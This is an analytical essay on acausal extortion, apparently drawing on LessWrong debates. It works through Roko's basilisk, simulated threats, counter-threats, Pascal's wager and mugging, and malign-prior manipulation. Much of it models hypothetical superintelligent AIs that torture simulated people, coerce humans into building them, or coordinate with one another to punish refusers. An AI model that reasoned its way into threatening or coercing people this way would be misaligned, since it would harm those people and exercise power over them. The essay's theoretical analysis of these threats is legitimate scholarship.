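Let w be the weight the threatener gives to the victim's existence. Let Δ be the amount by which the threat raises the chance that the victim does X, and G what the threatener gains if the victim does it. Let C be the expected cost of making the threat and carrying it out. A threatener that is out for gain should go ahead only if

w × Δ × G > C

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of how threats work, has an example that fits this rule. Alice and Bob own $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. Here w is 1, since she knows that Bob exists. Suppose he would never send the money unprompted, he gives in to the threat with probability c, and she always presses the button if he refuses. She expects to gain $1,000c and lose $500(1 − c), so the threat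 pays if c is more than 1/3.

Suppose Alice and Bob are now in separate rooms. She can no longer reach his money, so she threatens a copy of him that she runs in her own room. Punishing the copy would cost her $500, and she values what Bob would do in his room at $1,000. She pays for the punishment if the copy refuses, whether or not there is a real Bob, but she gains from the copy giving in only if the real Bob exists.

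| Weight Alice gives to Bob's existence | Chance of compliance above which the threat pays |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 33% |
| 1/10 | 83% |
| 1/100 | 98% |
| 1/1,000 | 99.8% |

This leaves out the cost of running the copy. If that cost were $5, no threat could be profitable at a weight of 1/1,000, because even a victim certain to obey would bring in only $1 on average.

A large enough gain reverses the result. If Bob could do something worth $1 billion to Alice, she would profit from threatening him at a weight of 1/1,000 as long as his chance of giving in was above about 1 in 2,000. The alien scenario needs a gain of this sort, such as a powerful machine that pursues the alien's goals on Earth. Few people could build one, and it is hard to see why an alien would use many resources to get a day of work from an ordinary person in a branch it can't observe. The alien would also have to care what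 happens in that branch, which is one of the obstacles Wyeth describes for simulators.

Δ is small if the victim doesn't know what X is. The asker suggested that an alien might want someone to leave a front door open on a Wednesday night, or to flush a straw down a toilet at 3 am, because of a long chain of consequences. A commenter replied that nobody can coerce you into doing what they want if you don't know what they want. The asker called this irrelevant, since the danger lay in understanding how such threats work. But it matters a great deal to the threatener, because if fear makes its victims do a thousand different things, hardly any of them will do X, and the threatener gains almost nothing from making the copies.

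*Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a 2026 LessWrong post, applies a similar test to an AI that wants to exist in as many possible worlds as it can. The resources needed to simulate and torture people would deter the AI only if they were worth more to it than the extra share of worlds it gains from the threat. The post suggests that the AI could save resources by punishing people only in a small, randomly chosen fraction of universes. But if the AI punishes in one universe out of 1,000, the victim's expected penalty also falls to a thousandth. To restore it, the AI would have to make each punishment a thousand times worse, and if that means running a thousand times as many copies, it saves nothing.

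Modelling the victim may take less computation than punishing them. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes Andrew Critch, who argues that advanced civilisations would not need to simulate each other, because writing out proofs about each other takes much less computation. He meant this to make acausal interactions seem more ordinary, but an anxious commenter found it scarier, understandably, since easier modelling makes more threats feasible. Proofs don't reduce the computation needed for punishment, because a threatener that wants to torture copies still has to run them.

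A threatener also does not have to model everyone. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), one player can give up some payoff to simulate another and decides how often to do so, while the other never knows whether it is being simulated. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reports that such simulation can lead to cooperation when only distrust prevents it, but can also leave players worse off by making new threats possible.

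Some agents might not make a threat even when it would be profitable. An updateless agent may reason that, before it knew its place in the world, it was as likely to be a victim as a threatener. *Factors of extortion scenarios* says that such an agent might never extort anyone if its decisions are correlated closely enough with those of other agents. This lowers the weight of threateners by an unknown amount, since an agent that thinks few others decide as it does would not have this reason to hold back.

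### Being feared without paying to punish

Even if a threat is worth making, the threatener must still decide whether to carry it out if the victim refuses, and by then it gains nothing by punishing. In a 2014 statement, Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle to Roko's argument. He did not rely on it, because some decision theories, including his own, allow agents to act for the sake of what others predicted about them.

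He also objects that a threatener would much rather be believed and then not pay to carry out the threat. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by betraying a partner who cooperates. For Alice, at a weight of 1/100 and a 50% chance of compliance, the threat brings in $5 on average and the punishments cost $250. If she skips the punishments and Bob is just as afraid, she keeps the $5 and saves the $250. She can bluff by doing nothing, since no message passes between the rooms.

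Alice has a reason to punish only if Bob can tell whether she really would. Yudkowsky thinks two AI systems that knew each other very well might manage this, but doubts that any human could, even by trying. A common way to prove that a threat is serious is to carry out part of it early. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that this doesn't work if the threatener can act only in the distant future, when the conflict is long over.

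A commenter under *Worrying less about acausal extortion* objected that punishing could still be worthwhile if it made people even slightly more likely to help the AI come into existence. This is true only if the increase comes from the AI's actual policy and not just from people's fear of it. If people would be equally afraid of an AI that secretly never punished anyone, then punishing them doesn't make them more likely to help.

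In the LessWrong thread, a commenter recalled someone asking whether a superintelligence could push the probability below 1 in 10<sup>24</sup>. Nate Soares, who developed functional decision theory with Yudkowsky, had answered "Flatly: yes." The incentive to bluff is a good reason to think punishment is unlikely, but it doesn't support a figure that precise. To justify it, we would have to be nearly certain about how a superintelligence makes decisions, but the argument assumes that humans know very little about that.

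This protection may also be temporary. Another commenter agreed that AI probably can't extort humans acausally, but worried that advanced AI systems, once they exist, might know one another well enough to make real threats. The argument from human ignorance would then no longer apply.

### Whether a rough model is enough

Defenders of the threat reply that the victim needs to understand only the superintelligence's decision whether to punish, and that most of what goes on in its mind doesn't affect that decision. According to *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, the argument for punishing people is simple, so a human who follows it already understands everything the decision depends on.

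The person who started the LessWrong thread made a similar point with chess. Nobody can predict the exact moves of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, but anyone who knows the rules can predict that it will usually give up a pawn rather than a queen. A critic in the thread replied that we have a good theory of chess and a vast number of recorded games, but no comparable understanding of acausal bargaining. That seems right, because a chess player knows what counts as winning and can check the prediction in the next game, while the victim doesn't know which decision theory the threatener uses and has never seen such an agent act.

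The 2026 post considers whether the AI could cheat by working through the argument for torture in a sealed-off part of its mind and then ignoring the conclusion. A human who imagined the AI would still picture it deciding to punish. The post answers that if the AI can reasonably ignore the argument, the human was wrong to find it convincing. This concedes the main point, because the human needs to know whether the AI would ignore the argument, and a rough model of the AI can't show that.

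A rough model may still frighten someone into obeying, but then a threatener has even less reason to punish. In his first reply to Roko, which *Roko's basilisk* quotes, Yudkowsky said that thinking about blackmailers in sufficient detail is the only thing that gives them a motive to follow through. He wasn't sure he knew enough detail himself.

### How the victim's policy changes the weight

If threateners respond to what they expect a victim to do, the weight the victim should give them depends on the victim's own policy. A threatener that wants something has no reason to threaten someone it knows would refuse. But some possible agents would hurt people without hoping to gain by it. Some of these, such as the pain-maximising AIs mentioned in *Is acausal extortion possible?*, would torture everyone, so they don't affect the victim's choice. An agent that values punishing disobedience for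 its own sake is a harder case, because it would punish refusers and spare everyone else.

Suppose the victim's prior gives a combined weight of 10<sup>-6</sup> to threateners seeking gain and 10<sup>-9</sup> to agents that punish disobedience for its own sake. Both kinds want the victim to do the same thing, X, which takes a day, and neither would hurt a victim who does it.

| Who punishes a victim whose policy is to refuse | Combined weight | Penalty at which doing X breaks even |
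| --- | --- | --- |
| Both kinds, whatever the victim's policy | About 10<sup>-6</sup> | About 1 million days |
| Those that punish for its own sake, and the 1% of the others that mispredict the victim | 1.1 × 10<sup>-8</sup> | About 91 million days |
| Only those that punish for its own sake | 10<sup>-9</sup> | 1 billion days |

A policy of refusing can therefore reduce the weight of the threat a thousandfold in this example, but not to zero, so a large enough penalty still favours doing X. The result depends on how common it is to punish disobedience for its own sake, and nobody has any evidence about that.

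The argument also assumes that the victim's policy comes first and that the threatener adjusts to it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents that can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly, and finds no obvious solution. If the victim will refuse, the threatener foresees this and gives up, but if the threatener commits itself to punishing, the victim foresees that and gives in.

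If only one side can predict the other, the side that can't may have the advantage. An AI that predicts a human perfectly will see if the human has committed to refusing. The human can't see whether the AI has committed to anything, so the AI's commitment doesn't affect what the human does. This helps the human only if the human's commitment is real and the AI wouldn't enjoy punishing a refusal.

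A causal agent can't use refusal this way, because it treats the number of simulations as already fixed. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* imagined an agent that has worked out that 99.9% of its copies are in simulations whose owners reward obedience. Under causal decision theory, it should obey, since it is probably one of those copies. An agent that would have disobeyed might never have had so many copies, but a causal agent ignores this.

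### Whether refusal can remove a belief

Two other commenters on Wyeth's post debated in 2025 whether refusal also protects an agent whose prior favours simulators. One suspected that the malign prior argument is more a problem about decision theory than about belief. Simulators copy an agent's observations only because they expect to influence it. If the agent ignores their simulation when deciding, they gain no influence and have no reason to run it. The commenter concluded that an agent that decides this way has zero probability of being in their simulation.

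The other replied that an agent needs a picture of its situation to choose an action, and it gets that picture from its prior, which the simulators may have corrupted. The agent wouldn't recognise their influence as an attack, since it would look like any other belief about the world. Nor can the agent ignore its beliefs on the grounds that they are meant to manipulate it, because that is a belief too. The commenter gave the example of an agent whose model of the world suddenly predicts a loss of 10<sup>10</sup> units of utility from most of the actions it could take. The model contains nothing about simulators, so the commenter asked what the agent was supposed to refuse.

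The first commenter's answer relied on logical counterfactuals, which describe how the world would differ if the agent's decision procedure gave a different output. The commenter admitted that nobody has a complete formal theory of these. The two also never agreed on what ignoring a simulation would mean.

Each of them seems right about a different kind of agent. Someone worried about the alien has an explicit story about what it wants, and can ask whether it would still make the threat if it expected a refusal. An agent that sees only a prediction of disaster can't ask this. Leike and Hutter's punishing environment is an extreme case because it is only a rule, with no motive that a refusal could remove. Even in the first case, the threat should get more than zero weight, because simulators could mispredict the agent, run the simulation out of curiosity, or punish disobedience for its own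 sake.

### Victims who cannot be sure they would refuse

Humans may also be unable to adopt the policy if, as *Is acausal extortion possible?* claims, nobody can commit to refusing with complete certainty. A commenter under *Worrying less about acausal extortion* makes the related point that even deeply understanding a decision theory is different from being an agent that follows it.

A victim doesn't always need to be certain to refuse in order to deter a threatener. At a weight of 1/100 and a gain of $1,000, Alice loses money by threatening anyone whose chance of giving in is below 98%, so even a very weak resolution to refuse is enough. At a weight of 1/1,000 and a gain of $1 billion, she profits from threatening anyone whose chance is above about 1 in 2,000, and few people could honestly claim that theirs is lower. The objection is therefore strongest when the victim could do something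 enormously valuable to the threatener at little risk to it, and much weaker when X is an ordinary day's work.

Reliably refusing to give in may not help if the threatener can't recognise it. Suppose Alice has only statistics about the people who think about such threats, and she knows that 1 in 100 of them would give in. In the billion-dollar case she would threaten the whole group, including someone who would never give in, because she can't tell that person apart. Her copies would be typical members of the group, so an unusually stubborn person is less likely to be one of them. But a stubborn person who did turn out to be a copy would be within Alice's reach, unlike Armstrong's dictator, who could ignore distant agents because nobody could hold the dictator's choices against humanity.

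## Counter-threats and when they cancel

Anyone who can imagine a threatener can just as easily imagine an agent that would punish people for giving in. If the two are equally likely and equally harsh, the victim gains nothing by obeying. Philosophers have debated a religious version of this reply since the eighteenth century, and most of their arguments also apply to threats.

### The many-gods objection

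The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is prudent to believe in God even without good evidence. Let p be the probability that God exists and rewards only believers. Craig Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager* (2018), sets out the reasoning like this:

EU(believe) = p × ∞ + (1 − p) × a finite amount = ∞

EU(do not believe) = a finite amount

In Pascal's wager, the infinite reward makes believing the better choice for any probability of God's existence above zero. Acausal extortion replaces that reward with a huge penalty, so obeying seems to be the better choice however unlikely the threatener is.

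Denis Diderot replied to Pascal's Wager that an imam could reason the same way. If one possible god saves only Christians and another saves only Muslims, believing in either religion has infinite expected utility, and the Wager gives no reason to prefer one. Neither god saves non-believers, so critics who want to defend disbelief add a third god, who saves only sceptics. They don't have to believe in this god, because any probability above zero gives disbelief infinite expected utility too.

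In *Betting against Pascal's Wager* (1994), Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober find only one of the traditional objections convincing: Pascal assumed a particular theology without justifying it. They also suggest a case with no god, in which undiscovered laws of nature give atheists eternal pleasure after death and theists eternal pain.

The equivalent for threats is an agent that punishes anyone who does X. It might be a rival of the threatener or dislike people who give in to extortion. An agent that rewards people for refusing has the same effect, since doing X then means losing the reward.

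### Why unequal probabilities still matter

If any probability above zero were enough for a counter-threat to cancel a threat, a far-fetched counter-threat could cancel even the most plausible threat. Duncan shows why this can't be right with two free lottery tickets, each with a prize of infinite happiness. An urn holds a million marbles, all black except one white. The first ticket wins if someone draws a black marble, and the second wins if they draw the white one. Both tickets have infinite expected utility, but it would be absurd to have no preference between them. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* (2021) sums up this reply as "probability matters".

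Duncan therefore replaces infinity with H, a finite number as large as one likes. Christian belief then beats disbelief only if

P(god who saves Christians) − P(god who saves sceptics) > f / H

where f is what the believer stands to lose in this life. As H grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so even a minute difference in probability settles the question. The sceptics' god has to be about as probable as the Christians' god, and not merely possible.

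Duncan thinks nobody can say which of the two is more probable. Scripture slightly supports the Christians' god, but it would be unjust to provide too little evidence for Christianity and then reward people for believing it anyway, and somewhat less unjust to reward those who respected the lack of evidence. Duncan considers both gods extremely improbable and doubts that anyone could detect a difference of, say, 0.001% between them. This evidence doesn't apply to threateners, who have no scripture and whom nobody expects to be just, so any difference between their weights has to come from something else.

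*Salvaging Pascal's Wager* (Jackson and Rogers 2019) shows that the size of a penalty matters as much as its probability. In its example, a man called Peter chooses between eight simplified worldviews, each with a probability, an amount of pleasure or pain per year after death, and a duration. Jackson and Rogers multiply by longer and longer times, rather than by infinity, and see which choice does best. Over 100 years atheism wins, because Peter gives it a probability of 50%. Over 100 trillion years Buddhism wins, and in the long run Islam does. Peter gives Islam, Hinduism and Mormonism 3% each, but the example makes the Muslim hell twice as painful as the other two. Universalism, on which everyone goes to heaven, has a probability of 20% but doesn't affect the ranking, just as an alien that tortures everybody gives nobody a reason to do X.

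Two threateners with equal weight don't offset each other if one threatens twice as much pain. Each threatener can pick its own penalty, which makes an exact match less likely.

Jackson and Rogers also answer the complaint that there are infinitely many possible gods by saying that every decision involves endless possibilities, most of which we always leave out. That is reasonable when someone is choosing a route to work, because the omitted possibilities rarely matter much. With threats, however, an omitted possibility may have stakes as high as any that are included. Someone who considers the alien that punishes refusal but leaves out the alien that punishes obedience has determined the answer by choosing which possibilities to include. Some defenders of the Wager would exclude gods that philosophers invented for the sake of argument, but that rule would also exclude the alien in another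 branch.

### Cancellation

To keep the arithmetic simple, let the weight of a threat be the probability that some agent exists and would carry it out. If one possible agent punishes people for not doing X and another punishes them for doing it, the earlier rule for when complying pays becomes

(weight of threat × its penalty) − (weight of counter-threat × its penalty) > cost of X

Suppose doing X means a loss of 50 and both penalties are 10<sup>9</sup>. If the threat has a weight of 10<sup>-6</sup>, refusing has an expected loss of 1,000. If the counter-threat has a weight of 0.9 × 10<sup>-6</sup>, it adds an expected loss of 900 to obeying. The counter-threat offsets 90% of the threat, but the remaining 100 is still twice the loss from doing X, so the victim should do X.

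The counter-threat needs at least 95% of the threat's weight before refusing is as good as obeying. With a larger penalty, the match has to be much closer:

| Weight of the counter-threat, as a share of the threat's | Net gain from doing X if the penalty is 10<sup>9</sup> | Net gain from doing X if the penalty is 10<sup>12</sup> |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 950 | 999,950 |
| 90% | 50 | 99,950 |
| 95% | 0 | 49,950 |
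| 99% | −40 | 9,950 |
| 99.995% | About −50 | 0 |

This is Duncan's inequality again, with the cost of X as f and the penalty as H. The two weights can differ by no more than the cost divided by the penalty, which is 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup> in the middle column and 5 × 10<sup>-11</sup> in the last. A victim who says that the threats "roughly cancel" has therefore not shown that refusing is right. (With infinitely many threateners and penalties that grow without limit, the total can even depend on the order in which one adds up the terms.)

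### Dilution

A victim can also have good reason to refuse when nobody would punish X. In the LessWrong thread where a commenter proposed equal weights, another commenter pointed out that there are so many possible agents, reacting in many ways to many kinds of conduct, that each has only a small share of whatever importance they have together.

Suppose threateners have a total weight of 10<sup>-6</sup>, split equally among 100 rival demands, such as one for a machine and another for a temple. Each threatener punishes anyone who doesn't meet its demand, and the victim has time to meet only one. The victim loses 50 by meeting a demand and 10<sup>9</sup> from each penalty.

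| | Expected penalty | Cost | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse them all | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Obey one | 990 | 50 | 1,040 |

Obeying one threatener prevents a loss of 10 but causes a loss of 50, so the victim should refuse. Having time to meet more demands would not help, because meeting each one would still cause five times the loss it prevented.

Cancellation requires two weights to be nearly equal. Dilution requires less, because the victim only needs to be sure that no single act satisfies more than 5% of the total. With an equal split, refusing is better whenever there are more than 20 rival demands. But dilution does not protect against ever larger penalties. At a penalty of 10<sup>12</sup>, obeying one of the 100 threateners saves 10,000, and refusing is better only if there are more than 20,000 rival demands.

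Jealous threateners, who punish people more for obeying a rival, strengthen the case for refusing. Jackson and Rogers discuss an objection they credit to Homer Simpson, who worried that if we have chosen the wrong god, we make him madder every time we go to church. If each of the 100 threateners doubles the penalty for people who obeyed one of its rivals, the expected penalty is 1,980 for obeying one and still 1,000 for refusing them all.

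### Punishment whatever one does

The person who posed the alien scenario objected that when demands conflict, you face torture whichever one you obey. One alien may want you to order chocolate ice cream, and another may want vanilla.

The complaint is partly right. Suppose the only threat comes from an agent that punishes people for ordering vanilla, with a weight of 10<sup>-6</sup> and a penalty of 10<sup>9</sup>. Ordering vanilla then carries an expected loss of 1,000, which the victim can avoid by ordering chocolate. If a second agent with the same weight and penalty punishes people for ordering chocolate, the victim faces an expected loss of 1,000 either way. The counter-threat makes the victim's prospects worse, but it removes any reason to prefer one flavour.

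The asker's deeper fear is that understanding such threats makes a person worth threatening. That might be a reason to avoid reading about the subject, but not to do X.

Rivalry may also make threats less common, because threateners gain less from them. Another commenter argued that the alien wants to copy people who will concentrate on its demand, but someone who has thought of one alien may well go on to think of many. In the earlier example where Bob's existence is not in doubt, Alice gains from a threat only if Bob's chance of giving in is above a third. If Bob gives in to one of 100 rival demands at random, her chance of success is 1%, so she should leave him alone. The expected harm from 100 rivals could then be lower than from a single threatener.

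### Reasons to doubt the symmetry

Ice cream is an easy case because nothing favours one flavour over the other. The asker thought that aliens' real demands would be less evenly spread. Survival, resources and power are useful for almost any purpose, so agents with very different final goals may share them as instrumental goals. If a single act would satisfy 30 of the 100 rivals, doing it would save 300 and lose 50.

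But agents that all want power each want it for themselves. If one alien wants Earth for its own machines and another wants Earth for different machines, they share an instrumental goal but make incompatible demands. The 30 rivals would have to want the same act from the victim, and sharing a type of goal doesn't ensure this.

The original poster in the other LessWrong thread made a more specific argument about AI systems that people might build on Earth. Almost any such system would want to exist, so it would favour people who helped create it. There is a real asymmetry here, because an AI that punished people for building it would be less likely to get built, whereas one can invent a god who punishes belief as easily as one who punishes disbelief. The critic in the thread answered that the counter-threat would come from a different AI. If systems A and B both want to exist and only one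 can control the future, B gains by punishing people who helped A.

The thread's author replied that slightly different versions of an AI might see themselves as the same being, as a person does after losing a brain cell, so helping one would please them all. The critic said that if a person can make only that small a difference, the AI has no reason to threaten them. The author answered that even a tiny change in the odds of controlling a whole universe would be worth a threat. That may be true, but it would give B just as much reason to make a threat.

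Some demands also stand out more than others. The Solomonoff prior gives more weight to a demand with a shorter program, and the thread's author thought fame could have a similar effect. Far more people have heard of Roko's AI than of an AI that punishes those who obey Roko's AI, so Roko's AI might be a Schelling point, an option people settle on without communicating because it is the obvious one. The critic thought that what poorly informed humans find obvious has very little influence on which AI comes to exist. The author accepted this but thought that what humans find obvious could influence how an AI behaves once it exists.

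A threatener has reason to want its demand to be well known, because people can't obey a demand they have never thought of. An agent that wants something would therefore have less reason to adopt a counter-threat that almost nobody imagines. But when a demand is well known, rivals know which act to punish. The critic also warned that people who give in to the most aggressive extortionists encourage others to make threats of their own. This warning concerns the victim's policy as well as the balance of weights.

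Finally, the threateners a person is likely to meet may have similar values. The thread's author argued that people on Earth would produce only a tiny sample of all possible minds, and that these would resemble one another. The author also doubted that every possible AI has an opposite. If an AI wanted to fill the universe with spherical planets made of water, it is hard to say what its opposite would want, and nobody is likely to build that opposite.

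But a counter-threatener doesn't need reversed values. An AI that wants forests could use the same matter as the AI that wants water planets, so it has a motive to punish anyone who helps that AI. Similar values might even make extortion less likely. The critic guessed that the largest group of possible AI systems would have values close to human ones, because attempts to give them such values might partly succeed, while the failures would produce widely varying values.

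Neither side offered figures, and the answer depends on them. Suppose one demand has a tenth of the total weight, so meeting it saves 100. If a counter-threat has 40% of that demand's weight, the victim should do X, because it saves 60 and loses 50. If the counter-threat has 60%, doing X saves only 40, and the victim should refuse. Nothing in the exchange lets anyone tell whether the figure is 40% or 60%.

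### When ignorance justifies equal weights

If we have no idea which demand is more likely, it seems natural to treat them as equally likely. In *Cluelessness* (2016), a paper about the remote consequences of ordinary acts, Hilary Greaves explains when this is reasonable. Helping an old lady across the road changes the timing of other people's journeys. That can affect which children they conceive, and so everything those children and their descendants do. The effects could include a murderous dictator in the 22nd century.

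Greaves shows that these good and bad effects almost certainly don't balance out. If many independent effects each add or subtract the same amount at random, the typical size of their total grows with the square root of their number. Similarly, if a million threateners existed and each demanded or forbade X at random, one side would typically outnumber the other by about 800.

But the person deciding doesn't know which way the imbalance goes. Every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator has an exact and equally plausible counterpart in which not helping her does. Greaves argues that we should give the two stories equal probability, which makes their contributions to expected utility cancel exactly. Similarly, if the 800 extra threateners are as likely to forbid X as to demand it, their existence makes no difference to the victim's choice.

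This reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, by which we give possibilities equal probability when we have no more evidence for one than for another. An unrestricted version is inconsistent because different ways of listing the possibilities lead to different probabilities. The same problem arises when we give equal weight to every imaginable agent.

A commenter on the alien scenario divided the possibilities into gods who reward us whatever we do, gods who torture us whatever we do, and no gods at all. Weighting these equally, the commenter gave a good or neutral outcome a probability of 2/3. But that figure depends on how the possibilities are divided, and splitting the torturers into those who continue forever and those who eventually stop would reduce it to 1/2.

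Greaves concludes that we should restrict the principle rather than give it up, even though nobody yet knows how to state the restriction. The principle is convincing when each possibility has an exact counterpart. She calls our position in cases like the old lady's *simple* cluelessness. In *complex* cluelessness, we have reasons to expect one act to have better remote effects, different reasons to expect the other to, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments aren't exact counterparts, so the principle doesn't tell us to give each side a probability of 1/2.

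If a possible alien wants someone to flush a straw down a toilet at 3 am, the victim faces a case of simple cluelessness. The chain of consequences that makes flushing useful to one alien has an exact counterpart in which flushing harms the alien's plans. The victim can give the two equal weight, so no penalty, however large, gives them a reason to flush the straw.

Roko's demand that people help to build an AI looks more like the bed nets case. The AI's wish to exist is a reason to expect a threat, and the likelihood of rival systems is a reason to expect a counter-threat. A victim can't treat these reasons as equally strong just because they are hard to compare. Ignorance therefore gives people less protection from the demands they are most likely to take seriously than from arbitrary ones.

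*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. If so, even the straw may be a less safe example than it looks.

Greaves considers two ways to think about the complex cases. On the orthodox Bayesian view, each person should settle on a probability and act on it, so one victim might reasonably obey while another reasonably refused. The alternative represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions, because the evidence doesn't favour any one of them. Suppose the threat has a weight of 10<sup>-6</sup>, but the victim can only place the counter-threat's weight between 0.5 × 10<sup>-6</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>-6</sup>. If the penalty is 10<sup>9</sup> and doing X itself loses the victim 50, the expected value of doing X ranges from a gain of 450 to a loss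 of 1,050.

Greaves describes a liberal rule on which an act is permissible unless some other act is better according to every function in the set. Under this rule the victim may refuse or obey, so it doesn't show that obeying would be a mistake. On a stricter rule, an act is permissible only if no alternative is better according to any function in the set, and here neither refusing nor obeying is permissible.

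### Rivals who share their influence

The calculations so far assume that rival threateners ignore one another. Xu considered how they might take one another into account, in a version of the malign prior argument about simulators who manipulate predictions. If simulators have all sorts of preferences, we might expect as many to push a decision one way as the other. Their efforts would cancel, and simulators who realised this would not bother trying.

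Xu gives two reasons why one side might still dominate. First, weight falls exponentially with complexity, so a single simple universe could have most of the influence under any particular version of the Solomonoff prior. Second, simulators with different values care about different decisions, so even if many have influence, perhaps only a few care about any given choice, and those few may not oppose each other.

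Xu then supposes that the simulators in 100 universes have equal influence and conflicting preferences. Those in each universe could try to influence a decision with a probability of 1%, and so expect a hundredth of the available resources instead of wasting their efforts on a stalemate. If each universe's simulators choose independently, exactly one universe acts on about 37% of decisions, none on 37%, and two or more on the remaining 26%. Xu thinks that simulators would keep to this arrangement for the reasons that motivate functional decision theory. They might also form collectives through acausal trade and push decisions in an agreed direction.

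If rivals take turns making threats, the threats no longer cancel, but each still carries only one rival's share of the total weight. In the example of 100 rivals with a total weight of 10<sup>-6</sup>, each threatener has a weight of only 10<sup>-8</sup>, so obeying it saves 10. If all 100 instead agreed to enforce one demand chosen by lot, obeying that demand would save 1,000.

The victim would have to know which demand had won. An agent using the Solomonoff prior might see the demand in its predictions, because the simulators would control those predictions. A person who only imagines the simulators has a 1 in 100 chance of guessing correctly, so obeying any one demand again saves 10. Pooling strengthens a threat against such a person only if the threateners settle on a demand that the person can work out independently.

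The poster who started the LessWrong thread suggested that AI systems without human values might differ in almost everything, but would all gladly trade human pain for a greater chance of existing, so they could agree to punish anyone who didn't help. The critic saw no reason for them to be allies, since they probably differ from one another as much as from systems with human values. Both were guessing, but the proposed agreement would also have to settle which AI people should help.

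### Norms against extortion

Distant agents might instead act together to discourage threats. In 2023 Andrew Critch argued that people who worry about acausal trade focus too much on deals between two isolated parties. According to *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, he expects an "acausal society" in which many civilisations reason about each other's values and help decide what conduct to tolerate. The post compares humanity to a child in a room full of adults, some friendly and some not, who have norms and laws among themselves.

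Critch thinks that respect for boundaries is likely to be among these norms, because it is simple and many kinds of beings depend on it. His examples of boundaries include cell membranes, a person's skin, a garden fence, a computer network's firewall and a national border. Respecting a boundary means getting consent from whoever is on the other side before crossing it. On a cosmic scale, a civilisation would need another's consent before filling its surroundings with copies of itself. In the LessWrong thread, the critic thought there might also be a norm against extortion. Carrying out threats wastes resources and makes victims worse off, so agents could find arrangements that were better by everyone's values.

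A counter-threat adds weight on the side of refusing by penalizing the victim for obeying, whereas a norm of this kind lowers the weight of the original threat by giving the threatener a reason not to make it. With a penalty of 10<sup>9</sup>, a loss of 50 from obeying and an initial weight of 10<sup>-6</sup>, the norm would have to deter more than 95% of threateners before the victim did better by refusing. At a penalty of 10<sup>12</sup>, it would have to deter more than 99.995%.

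Enforcement is difficult when the parties can't reach one another. Critch suggests that civilisations could refuse certain kinds of trade, as countries do in an embargo. This would deter a threatener that hoped to gain from acausal trade with the rest of the society, but not one that wanted nothing from it. A commenter on Critch's argument similarly pointed out that a being that knew it was all-powerful would probably have no interest in cooperating, though few beings could be sure they were all-powerful.

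Humans might not benefit from the norms even if they existed. The LessWrong thread raises the worry that superintelligent systems might protect one another but not us, just as people kill microbes with soap without qualms. Critch strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey acausal norms, and he notes that humans often treat one another badly despite having norms.

Critch also recommends doing what many distant civilisations would value, so that they all reward it, rather than making paperclips for one that happens to love them. This reverses the dilution, because an act that satisfies many agents has their combined weight. If 40 of the 100 rivals wanted the same thing, doing it would save 400 in the example instead of 10. Critch expects the widely shared values to include nonviolence, honesty and charity, which people already have reasons to practise without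 imagining anyone who would punish them.

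## Penalties that grow faster than probabilities shrink

A threatener with a weight of 2<sup>-100</sup> can still control the victim's decision if the penalty is large enough. If the threatener demands a day's work, the penalty must be as bad as more than about 10<sup>30</sup> days of work. Anyone can write down a larger penalty than that in a few characters.

### Short names for huge numbers

Under the Solomonoff prior, a few extra bits can increase a penalty by far more than they reduce its weight. Yudkowsky shows this in *Pascal's Mugging* with a notation in which 3↑3 means 3<sup>3</sup>, or 27, and 3↑↑3 means 3↑(3↑3), which is 7,625,597,484,987. The next step, 3↑↑↑3, is a tower of exponents with 7,625,597,484,987 threes. A short program can compute it, so the program for a threat to torture 3↑↑↑3 copies is hardly longer than the program for a threat to torture a thousand.

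Suppose that a threat takes 100 bits more than the ordinary world and that each larger penalty below takes another 10 bits to specify.

| Penalty in days | Extra bits | Weight | Expected loss from refusing, in days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10<sup>10</sup> | 100 | 8 × 10<sup>-31</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>-21</sup> |
| 10<sup>100</sup> | 110 | 8 × 10<sup>-34</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>66</sup> |
| 10<sup>10<sup>10</sup></sup> | 120 | 8 × 10<sup>-37</sup> | About 10<sup>9,999,999,964</sup> |

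In the last row, the weight removes only 36 of the penalty's ten billion zeros.

The mugger in Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* uses smaller numbers. Pascal gives a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes, however generous. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for a wallet worth one happy day, so Pascal expects to gain 99 days by handing it over. The trick works because Pascal states his probability before he hears the offer.

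In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) objects that numbers of this size don't raise the problem he had in mind. He would readily give a stranger's claim to magic powers a probability below 1 in 10<sup>18</sup>. Even if the stranger offered to save 10<sup>100</sup> lives, a sceptic could answer that a full description of the stranger's mind and home universe takes more than 332 bits, which puts its weight below 10<sup>-100</sup>. This answer fails if the offer is to save 10<sup>10<sup>100</sup></sup> lives, because the description would have to be more than 10<sup>100</sup> bits long, and the observable universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. A mugger needs a number built by exponentiating at least twice to outgrow a weight that falls exponentially with description length.

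### De Blanc's theorems

For any penalty the victim considers, a slightly longer program describes a worse one. An agent that considers every hypothesis must therefore add up an infinite series of penalties, each weighted by its probability. Peter de Blanc proved that under fairly general conditions this series has no finite sum.

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that feeds a number into an unknown environment and gets a number back. It has tried finitely many inputs so far. He makes three assumptions:

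- The agent's hypotheses include every environment that a computer could carry out and that fits the results so far.
- Each of these hypotheses has a weight above zero, and a computer can work out from the program some positive number that the weight is not below.
- The agent's utility function has no limit, and its size is always at least that of some computable function that also has no limit.

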